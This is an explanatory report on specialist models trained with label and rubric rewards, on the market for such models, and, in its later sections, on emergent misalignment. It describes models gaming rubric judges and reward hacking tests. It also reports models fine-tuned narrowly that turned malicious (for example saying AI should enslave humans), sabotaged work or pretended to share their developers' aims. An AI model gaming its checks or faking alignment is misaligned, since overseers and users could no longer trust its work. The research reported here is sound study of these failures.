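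The researchers first bought training labels from non-experts, and many were wrong. Asking investors to redo them all would have been expensive, so the researchers trained a model on these labels, ran it on the same documents, and sent investors only the cases where its output differed from the label. If a model can't reproduce a label it was trained on, either the case is hard or the label is wrong. The method can miss mistakes that the labellers made consistently, since the model would learn to copy them.

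The researchers then trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, and tested it on documents they had held back:

| Model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-235B after ordinary group-average RL | 73.5 |
| Best general model, with the best prompts | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-235B with the final training method | 84.7 |

The specialist got 15.3% of cases wrong and the best general model 21.8%, so the specialist made about 30% fewer mistakes. The general model also cost nearly 14 times as much per task to run.

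After ordinary RL, Qwen still scored below the best general model. To surpass that model, the researchers made three changes: they trained on the tasks in rotation, one batch at a time, used a different formula to limit each update, and added on-policy distillation from Qwen's own best earlier version. Removing any one change lowered accuracy to between 72.2% and 74.6%, roughly the level reached with ordinary RL. The changes may depend on each other, but the researchers report no repeated runs or margins of error, so chance could explain some of this pattern.

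The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the comparison isn't independent, because both companies have something to sell. Outsiders also can't easily repeat it, because the investors' labels are a large part of what makes the model valuable.

### How a label becomes a reward

A model can learn from an investor's recorded decision even if the investor never explains it. A program can compare the model's answer with the decision and return 1 for a match or 0 otherwise, as it would for a maths problem. The investor's private judgement can then be the basis for a verifiable reward, but the model has to work out for itself how to reach the same answer.

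Accuracy here means agreement with Bridgewater's investors, whereas a maths answer is correct for everyone. Another fund might want to read about small share listings, for example, and would label them differently. Part of the general models' shortfall therefore comes from not knowing one firm's preferences rather than from weakness in finance. The method also requires judgements that can be expressed as a category or a page number, which rules out most letters, memos and treatment plans.

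Label quality matters a good deal. Some researchers had claimed that RLVR works almost as well with wrong answers as with right ones, but Bridgewater (2026) found that their supposedly wrong data contained many correct answers. Training on a more carefully chosen set of wrong labels lowered test accuracy by more than 9%, and newer training algorithms didn't recover the loss. Later evidence on random rewards is consistent with this.

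### Scoring work that has no answer key

A rubric breaks a judgement into smaller ones that a model can mark. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where *c*<sub>*j*</sub> is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if not, and *w*<sub>*j*</sub> is the weight of that criterion. With a single criterion that a program can check, this is the ordinary verifiable reward.

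One question in their medical data is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates that a full correction would take 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but recommends only about 150 at first because rapid correction has its own risks. Suppose answer A applies the formula and recommends all 780, while answer B recommends 150, explains why and warns about rapid correction, but shows no calculation.

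| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation, then the lower safe dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Says that the test result calls for caution | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions the risk of rapid correction | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
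| **Reward** | **5.3 in total** | **1.7/5.3 = 0.32** | **2.6/5.3 = 0.49** |

B, the safer answer, scores higher, but A still earns about a third of the marks despite giving a dangerous dose. If a lenient judge accepted A's arithmetic for the fourth criterion and overlooked the missing safe dose, A's score would rise to 0.45, almost the same as B's. A simple check of the dose would have given A 0 and B 1.

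Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking it for one score out of ten. This worked better overall than adding up fixed weights, although it makes the reason for a score harder to see.

### Medical models trained on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B with the group-average method on about 20,000 medical prompts. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini judged 16 attempts at each prompt. They tested the trained model on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations. According to *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a report on a Chinese medical model, 262 doctors wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria.

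The best rubric method beat a judge with no rubric by up to 31%. That is a relative gain, not a difference in points. A second experiment shows where the improvement came from. The models trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and took a test of 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| RL, judge gives a mark out of ten | 23.9 |
| RL, judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7 |
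| RL, model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| RL, human-written rubric | 34.8 |
| RL, model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. A model could write rubrics about as well as people could if it had a good answer to work from. Expert answers therefore seem harder to obtain than lists of criteria.

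In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded answers both in training and on the HealthBench test, so a model that had only learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rated highly would also have scored well. This is less of a concern for the models trained separately on about 20,000 science prompts, because their test, GPQA-Diamond, is multiple-choice. On that test, training with rubrics beat training with a judge that had no rubric by at most 7% in relative terms.

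Papers on later medical models report bigger gains. *ConRub-Med* (2026) describes a model that scored 39.0% on HealthBench's hard questions, 32.7 points above Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and gained 17.4 points on GPQA-Diamond. On six of nine benchmarks, it came first among the open-weight models tested. Two experts rated 99.3% of the paper's rubric criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% for rubrics from a single generator.

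Comparisons with the leading general models are harder to trust. On the hard questions, *Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports a score of 44.4 for its own medical model and 42.0 for GPT-5.2. *Cura 1T*, which describes another healthcare model, reports 36.8 for that model and 31.5 for the newer GPT-5.5. OpenAI's models are unlikely to have become ten points worse at medicine between versions, so the two developers probably used different settings or judges. If so, a lead of two or five points over a general model could easily depend on who ran the test.

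### How models game a rubric

Rubric scores can rise without the answers getting better. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and noise. The biases include favouring long answers, flattery and answers that assert their own quality. RL raises the total score, and nothing in the method ensures that the increase comes from true quality.

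In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, also at Scale AI, measured how much of the rise was real. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with each of two judges. The weaker was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used, and the stronger was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 mark the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the weighted share of the training judge's newly accepted criteria that all three outside judges rejected.

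With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it didn't grow, staying between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

The wrongly accepted answers fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion with several requirements, as in the bicarbonate example. In the second, it gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the third, it accepted a related idea in place of the right one. Both judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

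However, a better judge doesn't correct the flaws in a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues used the three outside models to compare the medical model's answers before and after training with the strong judge. With the rubric, the outside models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they chose the answers from before training on 78.4%. On scales of 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

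The content of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while under 9% depended on the answer being true or leaving something out. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what a good answer should mention. During training, answers got longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

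This evidence is limited because all the judges were language models and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once. They also show only that the changes occurred together, not that the missing penalties caused the decline. Still, a long answer with more errors is worse for a doctor or lawyer, regardless of its rubric score.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in the rubric before training starts. Adding more criteria about mistakes may not help. When Gunjal and colleagues removed theirs, the score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that models are bad at predicting which mistakes to warn against, which would leave an important job for human experts. Researchers can also combine rubrics with checkable answers where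 both exist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which the combination beat either reward alone.

### Harvey's legal model

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, used rubric rewards on much longer tasks. To make its Tenet model, it trained the open-weight model Kimi K3 on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments. Each began with a short request, written as if by a partner in the firm, and a folder of client documents. The model had to search the folder, read the relevant files and write the finished document, sometimes over more than 1,000 turns. The reward combined a rubric score, based on 50 criteria on average, with a count of the legal issues solved and a bonus for meeting every criterion.

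Harvey tested Tenet on new tasks from its own Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), where a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion. The pass rate rose by 9 points and almost doubled, so Tenet presumably still fails about four tasks in five. But the standard is strict, since a model that met each of 50 criteria 97% of the time, independently, would pass only 22% of tasks. Tenet ranked second on LAB. In Cursor's tests, the more general Grok 4.7 scored 19.6% on LAB, probably close to Tenet's level.

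The training seems to have mostly improved Tenet's ability to carry out legal work, rather than its legal reasoning. On the hard questions of PRBench, a Scale AI test that asks for written professional answers, Tenet scored 36.8% and Kimi K3 36.0%, a difference Harvey calls statistically insignificant. Harvey reasonably presents its results on knowledge tests as evidence that the training did no damage, but they also suggest that the training taught Tenet little law.

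Harvey reports bigger improvements on APEX Agents, a test of long professional tasks from the data company Mercor. Harvey ran Tenet in its own harness but took the other models' scores from Mercor, which uses a different one. Moving Kimi K3 into Harvey's harness, without further training, raised its score from 58.8% to 67.5%. Tenet's lead over other models therefore reflects both its training and better tools, although some models did worse in Harvey's harness.

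The closest thing to an outside check was another of Mercor's tests, in which Mercor itself ran Tenet on 100 private legal tasks without showing them to Harvey. That protects against leaked questions, but Mercor isn't fully independent because it also helped build Tenet's training data.

### Synthetic tasks for several professions

The start-up Paper Instruments uses rubrics across finance, law, consulting and business operations. Its *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (14 October 2026) describes a model trained from the open-weight GLM-5.3 Flash entirely on software-generated tasks.

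The company considered using real customer requests but found that they leave out too much. A user who asks for the profit margins of the top ten medical technology companies may mean the top ten by revenue, and a reward based on that reading would penalise a model for ranking them by market value. Tasks written by experts avoid this problem but cost too much to produce in large numbers. Bridgewater took nearly the opposite approach. It wanted its model to absorb the unstated preferences of its own investors, while a company selling one model to many firms has good reason to keep any single client's preferences out.

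The criteria in Paper Instruments are carefully worded. In one task, a board needs to know which parts of a forecast it can approve now and which must wait for a lawyer's clearance. A criterion that required a particular phrase would reject two of three good answers. One that required "a useful forecast update" would accept the good answers but also three incomplete ones. The actual criterion requires the answer to separate what the board can approve now from what must wait, so it accepts all the good answers and none of the incomplete ones.

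In the company's own tests, Ultramarine beat its base model on all six benchmarks, by 4.1 points on average, and used 6.5% fewer tokens. On an internal set of professional tasks, it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and came within three points of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. It cost $0.13 per task, compared with $6.96 for Opus 5.5 and $1.26 for GPT-6 Sol.

Training raised the specialist's score by about four points, but it probably explains little of why the specialist costs less than the general models. GLM-5.3 Flash uses only 18 billion of its 320 billion parameters for each token, so it was already cheap to run before the training. The company also ran the general models at their maximum reasoning setting, which makes them expensive.

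### Noeri's claims

The boldest claims come from Noeri, a company that adapts open-weight models to customers' problems. In Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), from 23 November, it announced that its systems outperform Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol "at a fraction of the cost". Other organisations created the eight tests, but Noeri ran them. These are the best scores it gives for each system, in per cent:

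| Test | Noeri | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench (finance and law) | 66.0 | 55.4 | 40.2 |
| Harvey's LAB (law) | 40.5 | 18.5 | 7.7 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (business operations) | 50.4 | 35.8 | 22.0 |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 67.8 | 56.0 | 48.9 |
| HealthBench Professional (healthcare) | 66.1 | 59.2 | 61.0 |
| MLCR (medical records) | 79.9 | 79.9 | 73.5 |
| DrugDiscoveryBench (drug discovery) | 75.7 | 74.8 | 75.8 |
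| LabBench2 (biology research) | 80.0 | 70.3 | 81.4 |

Noeri reports that its system tied with Opus on medical records and finished slightly behind GPT-6.2 Sol on the last two tests. Both losses are well within the margins of error, so these three of the eight tests show no clear accuracy advantage for specialisation over the better general model. The system was cheaper than its closest rival on all three, but its best result on AutomationBench cost $0.49 per task, compared with $0.35 for the best Opus result.

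The big leads in law and finance would be impressive if they were confirmed. On PRBench, the DeepSeek model Noeri started from scored 48.7% at its maximum reasoning setting, so Noeri's process added 17.3 points. That process changes the training data, the harness and the model together, so the scores can't show how much of the gain came from training. PRBench also grades answers against rubrics, and Mahmoud and colleagues saw scores on this kind of test rise while the answers got worse. Having a panel of lawyers compare the answers without a rubric would provide much stronger evidence than another ten points on PRBench.

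### Would better instructions close the gap?

General models may lose these comparisons only because their prompts don't explain what the experts want. Bridgewater's study strongly supports this. Written instructions raised the general models' scores from about 50% to the mid-70s, a much larger gain than the 6.5 points that separated the best of them from the trained specialist. Comparing a specialist with a general model on a one-line prompt therefore mostly measures the effect of the prompt.

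The remaining gap is harder to interpret because Bridgewater's researchers don't report giving the general models similar documents with the investors' decisions attached. Medprompt, which combined such examples with a vote over several answers, raised GPT-4's score on medical questions by 8.8 points. A gain that large would have been more than enough to overtake Bridgewater's model, though it might not carry over to sorting financial documents. Bridgewater's researchers also note that GPT-5.4 was barely more accurate than GPT-5.2 on their tasks, so waiting for a newer general model may not help much when the missing information is private.

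Rubrics raise a different problem. Putting the criteria for the bicarbonate question in a prompt would practically give away the answer, and no one has such a list for a new patient. A hospital can write only general advice in advance, such as to be accurate, complete and concise. Gunjal and colleagues found that training with a fixed list of that sort worked less well than training with rubrics written for each question. A model probably learns something from thousands of specific cases that is hard to put into one set of instructions.

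A fair test would compare the specialist with two versions of a leading general model, one given the investors' corrected labels as examples retrieved for each document and one fine-tuned on those labels. The version with retrieved examples might well be as accurate as the specialist. But the examples would make every prompt longer, and a firm that filters thousands of documents a day could still choose the specialist because it costs less to run.

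## The market for specialist models

A specialist that costs less per task, like Bridgewater's document filter, still has to save enough to cover its training cost before a better general model replaces it. Companies that sell AI to professionals can avoid that risk by renting general models, and Harvey, the legal software company, has tried both approaches. But a supplier can withdraw its model or start selling to the same customers. In 2026 OpenAI launched its own legal product and announced that it would cut off Cursor, a decision it later reversed.

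### Who supplies what

Developers of general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly keep their parameters private and charge for use. Other developers, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, publish open-weight models that specialists can start from. Training services supply the processors and software for reinforcement learning. Bridgewater used Tinker, the service from Thinking Machines, and Harvey trained Tenet using Fireworks.

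Another group of companies sells training and test tasks written with experts. Snorkel AI, for example, helped Harvey collect questions about US case law that leading models couldn't answer even with web search, according to Legal Support Network's *Introducing BigLaw bench*. Application companies such as Harvey and Cursor sell the finished product to lawyers or programmers.

Control of the model depends on the arrangement:

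| Arrangement | Who holds the parameters | Who supplies the tasks or data | Who deals with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| An application company rents a general model | the model's developer | the model's developer | the application company |
| A company fine-tunes OpenAI's model on OpenAI's service | OpenAI | the company | the company |
| A company trains an open-weight model | the company, if the training service hands them over | the company, often with hired experts | the company |
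| A developer adapts its own general model to a profession | the developer | the developer | the developer, or an application company that builds on it |

Harvey's contracts with its model suppliers also bar them from storing customer data, letting employees read it or training on it, according to *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design* (Grupen, 2026). Grupen, who works at Harvey, says that having several suppliers helps the company enforce these terms.

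### OpenAI's fine-tuning service

OpenAI sold RL as a product called reinforcement fine-tuning. The customer writes a grader that scores each answer, and OpenAI trains one of its reasoning models to score higher. When the service opened for o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, VentureBeat described the result as a private version of the model that the customer uses through OpenAI's servers. The customer can't move this version to another host the way it could move a copy of an open-weight model.

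OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. New customers lost access on 7 May 2026, and customers who hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI set o4-mini's retirement for 23 October 2026, about 18 months after its release, so a customer who finished training a version in April 2026 would have had about six months to use it.

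Tessl, a software company, contrasts the closure with OpenAI's advice in 2025, which compared a fine-tuned model to a tailored suit. Tessl says that better general models have reduced the need for tuning. Other suppliers still expected demand in early 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) announced a similar service for Qwen and OpenAI's open-weight models in February. Microsoft (2026) expanded its service for o4-mini on 16 April, six days before OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from its own platform.

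OpenAI also gives less notice when it retires specialised versions of its models, at least three months compared with six for ordinary ones. In July 2026 it shut down five Codex models and recommended newer general models as replacements.

### Harvey's move away from a custom model, and back

By 2024 Harvey had built a custom model of US case law with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Harvey*, written for prospective customers, Harvey first tried fine-tuning general models and giving them a search system. Neither worked well enough for legal research, where a lawyer needs cases that support a particular argument. The two companies then trained a model on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens, starting with Delaware and expanding to the whole country.

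In a test run by Harvey, lawyers at ten large firms compared answers from the custom model and GPT-4, and preferred the custom model's answers 97% of the time. Harvey's co-founder Winston Weinberg said this was usually because its answers were longer and more complete. OpenAI doesn't mention giving GPT-4 any way to look up cases, so the result doesn't show how the custom model compares with GPT-4 plus good search. LawNext (2024) reported that Harvey planned to add case law from other countries.

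General models caught up quickly. In May 2025, Harvey added models from Anthropic and Google and reported that seven models beat the system it had originally tested on BigLaw Bench, its own set of legal tasks (Harvey, 2025). Three of the seven came from developers other than OpenAI. All seven ran inside Harvey's software, so the software remained useful whichever model it used. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that general models' scores rose from about 60% in GPT-4o's generation to 90% in GPT-5's.

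Sacra's *Harvey shifts to workflow orchestration*, which is investor research, says that Harvey scrapped its custom model because general models had overtaken it. That's plausible, but Harvey's own announcements give other reasons for using several models. One is that different models were best at different legal tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, drafted well but struggled with the rules of evidence. Small weaknesses also add up over a long job, since a system that completes 80% of the work at each of three steps completes only about half overall. Grupen adds that Harvey can switch models if a supplier has an outage, and that some law firms want to exclude particular suppliers.

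Five months after Grupen's post, Harvey announced Tenet, the specialist it had trained from Kimi K3. It had also worked with the start-up Applied Compute to train another open-weight model, GLM-5.1. ZenML's *Post-Training a Frontier Legal AI Agent Through Full-Stack Optimization* (2026) reports that this model met 91.3% of the criteria on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, more than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. The share of criteria met is a much more lenient measure than the pass rate Harvey reported for Tenet.

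Tenet was a research preview rather than a finished product, according to GMagazine, and Harvey trained it without customer data. One of Harvey's aims is to let law firms own specialised models rather than rent them. The trade publication Artificial Lawyer argues that this kind of training is coming back, according to Practice Source's *Harvey Trains Open Source Models To Encode Law Firm Workflows*. Companies had rejected it earlier because they expected general models to make it pointless.

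The two models' different purposes help explain the return. The 2024 model added knowledge of case law, much of it public, which later general models could learn or look up. Tenet's training consisted mainly of practice at carrying out long assignments. But developers can train general models on long assignments too, so those models could supersede Tenet as they did its predecessor.

Cursor went from renting models to training its own, Composer, the reverse of Harvey's change in 2025. Tunguz, an investor, points out that Cursor's suppliers had competing products and that relying on them squeezed its profit margins. Harvey now has a similar problem.

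### A supplier that enters the same market

OpenAI launched Astra for Law on 17 September 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI's Astra for Law* describes it as the general model GPT-6 Astra with legal settings, tools and a search index of more than 230 million web addresses. The index covers over 99.9% of published US case law that sets precedent, through a partner. Harvey and its rival Legora can build products on Astra for Law, but OpenAI also sells it directly to law firms.

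In OpenAI's own test on 200 research questions, Astra for Law passed the correctness check on 54%, compared with 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search. In November, an outside evaluator, Artificial Analysis, tested an updated version on 120 assignments written by Harvey. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* reports that the updated version earned full credit on 20.8% of them, compared with 15.0% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the general model it uses, a difference of about seven assignments.

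OpenAI describes the updated version as GPT-6.2 Astra plus a legal search index and instructions. If those are the only differences, a developer can get a sizeable gain in legal performance without training a specialist model. Harvey found search inadequate in 2024, but it was using much weaker models.

Business Standard reports that Thomson Reuters, the legal publisher, already uses its own specialist model in part of CoCounsel Legal, its software for lawyers. The company has a large store of legal information to train on, though OpenAI's index shows that case law alone won't keep competitors out.

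### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI said it would stop supplying its models to Cursor. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, citing a broken contract at Twitter and Elon Musk's admission under oath that xAI, now also part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the end date, the longest notice the contract allowed, and said it would not provide new models before then.

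IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision would also have a commercial effect by strengthening Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said that Cursor had trusted OpenAI as "neutral infrastructure". But The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* reports that he also said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of user traffic. Cursor had its own models and several other suppliers, so it was in a much better position than a company whose product relies on a single outside model.

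The cutoff never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new deadline. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in Grok Build, as Cursor is now called. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the deal covers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and adds protections on how SpaceX can use the models' outputs. These protections could make distillation harder.

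The companies haven't published the price or explained the protections in detail, and OpenAI hasn't said why it changed its mind. Clubic repeats two guesses from TechCrunch: that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data-centre capacity to OpenAI.

Application companies have little legal protection when a provider stops supplying them with models. Europe's rules on switching between cloud services protect only customers who choose to leave a provider, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

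### When a specialist pays for itself

Suppose a company spends *C* dollars to build a specialist that saves *s* dollars per task and handles *n* tasks a day. It recovers its money after

$$T=\frac{C}{s\,n}\ \text{days}$$

A specialist that costs $2 million and saves $0.50 on each of 10,000 tasks a day saves $5,000 a day, so it needs 400 days. If a better general model replaces it after 120 days, it has saved $600,000 and the company has lost $1.4 million. The table gives the profit or loss for other volumes and lifetimes:

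| Tasks per day | Days to break even | Replaced after 120 days | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | −$1.94 million | −$1.82 million | −$1.64 million |
| 10,000 | 400 | −$1.40 million | −$0.18 million | +$1.65 million |
| 50,000 | 80 | +$1.00 million | +$7.13 million | +$16.25 million |

At 1,000 tasks a day, the specialist would need almost 11 years to break even, longer than any language model is likely to stay in use. At 50,000 tasks a day, it makes money even if it is used for only 120 days. That is a short but realistic lifetime, since Cursor dropped Composer 2 from its documentation less than four months after releasing it.

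The break-even time is very sensitive to the saving per task. Composer 2.5 cost $3.70 less per task than Claude Code with Opus at its highest setting, and a saving that large would cut the break-even time from 400 days to 54. But the saving should be measured against the cheapest general model that does the job well enough, which is often much cheaper than the best one. A new general model may also reduce the saving without eliminating it. If the saving fell to $0.25 after 120 days, the company would take 680 days in total to break even.

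Replacing a specialist model costs less when the company can reuse the tasks and graders it built for the first one. Suppose reusing them brings the cost of the second specialist down to $500,000. The second then pays for itself in 100 days, and building a new version every 120 days is slightly profitable. The first $2 million was partly an investment in those tasks and graders, so judging it by the life of one model understates its value. However, the formula leaves out the cost of the engineers who keep the model running and of any extra mistakes it makes.

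### A few large suppliers, or many specialists?

Harvey's experience supports the case for concentration. General models improved quickly on its benchmark, and every customer got each improvement without paying for training. OpenAI can also add a search index and sell to law firms itself. A law firm that runs its own model needs processors, specialist staff, security checks and regular replacements. Activant Capital, an investor, expects few firms to want to take this on.

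Activant Capital also argues that open-weight models are closing the gap. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning questions, it reports scores of 88.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 80.8% for DeepSeek V3. It puts the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro at 80.3%, slightly below V3, so the test may no longer measure much of what has improved. A small gap on LegalBench is therefore weak evidence of how models compare on long legal assignments.

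No public survey appears to separate spending on specialist models from spending on general ones, and the available figures are narrower. Tunguz reports that xAI's models processed nearly 6 trillion tokens a week by November 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. By April 2026 that had fallen to 0.6 trillion. Customers who switch that easily make it hard for one supplier to dominate, but they could abandon a specialist just as quickly.

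The better argument for having many specialist models is that firms like Bridgewater have their own preferences, and no amount of general progress would determine whose judgement a model should follow. Good instructions and examples might be enough for many firms, so a separate model is most attractive to a firm that makes many similar decisions.

Even a market with many specialists could depend on a few base models. Composer, Tenet, Bridgewater's filter and Ultramarine all started from Chinese open-weight models. A supplier can't take back a model a company has already downloaded, but a government can restrict its use. According to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, which relays a CNBC story, Cursor told two US congressional committees that it would look into phasing them out. The committees proposed banning Chinese models from federal computer systems and from work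 on federal contracts. They also concluded that no American open model matches the Chinese ones on both price and performance, so a developer who had to switch would probably pay more or start from a weaker base.

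## Narrow training that changes behaviour in unrelated situations

Developers expect training on legal or medical work to change a model's skills, but some narrow training also changes how the model responds to unrelated requests. In the best-known experiment, a model trained to write insecure code began giving malicious answers to everyday questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what developers and users intend. They have since produced it with RL as well as SFT, though nearly always from data or rewards that encouraged bad behaviour. A less dramatic but probably more common side effect of ordinary specialisation is that the model stops refusing dangerous requests.

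### Insecure code and malicious answers

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, Nature, 2026) describes an effect the researchers first reported in 2025. They used SFT to train GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding tasks. Each example answer contained only code with a security flaw, and no comment or warning. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks, as expected.

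The researchers asked the trained model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored the answers for harm, and the researchers left out incoherent ones. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. In some answers, the trained model claimed that AI should enslave humans, and in others it praised Nazi ideology or recommended crimes. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for some weaker models.

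Control models trained on secure answers to similar tasks did not become misaligned. Nor did those trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security, so the flawed code alone can't be responsible. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent behind the answers matters, since giving a teacher insecure code on request is helpful, while slipping it into an answer for someone who wants working code is hostile.

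The format of a question also affected how misaligned the answers were. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on nearly 15,000 number sequences written by a model that had been instructed to be evil. The training data left out those instructions but contained many numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same structure as the training examples. Models trained on insecure code also gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply as a Python program.

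### Rewarding wrong advice

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a narrow task may change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations for a fairly simple reason. If the model is trained to imitate, word for word, bad answers that another model was instructed to write, it may pick up that model's whole manner. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model receives only a score, so it has no such answers to imitate.

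Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested both methods at OpenAI. For SFT, they had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including law, health and personal finance. Training on wrong answers in any field caused broad misalignment, but training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

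For RL, Wang and colleagues used o3-mini, a reasoning model, and a version of it without safety training. One judge rewarded inaccurate answers and another rewarded accurate ones, in four fields (programming, health, law and car maintenance). The models rewarded for inaccurate answers became more misaligned as training went on. They also became less coherent, so the researchers tested the latest checkpoint of each that was incoherent less than 5% of the time. The version without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the ordinary o3-mini. The SFT experiments showed no such difference, perhaps because an RL model trains on its own answers, so its starting behaviour matters more.

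The measure counted only malicious intent towards people and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so a model could give a lot of bad advice and still score zero.

### When the model learns to cheat

No company is likely to reward wrong legal advice on purpose. Reward hacking is a more realistic cause of misalignment because it can happen unintentionally, as it did with Composer 2.5. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), using coding tasks from its production training. According to a later study, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Anthropic combined RL on these tasks with training on artificial documents. The resulting model was misaligned on all of Anthropic's evaluations, which covered sabotage, cooperation with malicious people and pretending to share its developers' aims.

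Anthropic found three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training based on human preferences, and "inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that shortcuts are acceptable for the exercise. The model may still cheat, but it no longer disobeys anyone by doing so. Similarly, training a model on insecure code did not cause wider misbehaviour when a teacher had requested the code.

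Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used open-weight models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models reliably learned to cheat and became severely misaligned on some tests, but misalignment rates were not consistently high across all tests. When the researchers added a KL penalty, the models still cheated, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the task. The RL-only study found reward hacking without severe misalignment.

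*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives firmer support, averaging four or five separate RL runs for each condition. It found that reward hacking raised misalignment, while inoculation prompting and tasks that were harder to cheat on reduced it. It also trained the model on artificial documents meant to instil a belief that would offer similar protection. Behavioural tests suggested that the model had absorbed the belief, yet reward hacking still made it more misaligned. These studies make it likely that cheating can spread into other behaviour, but how far it spreads depends heavily on the set-up, and outsiders can't rerun the strongest demonstration, which used Anthropic's own training environments.

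### Why a general change may be easier to learn

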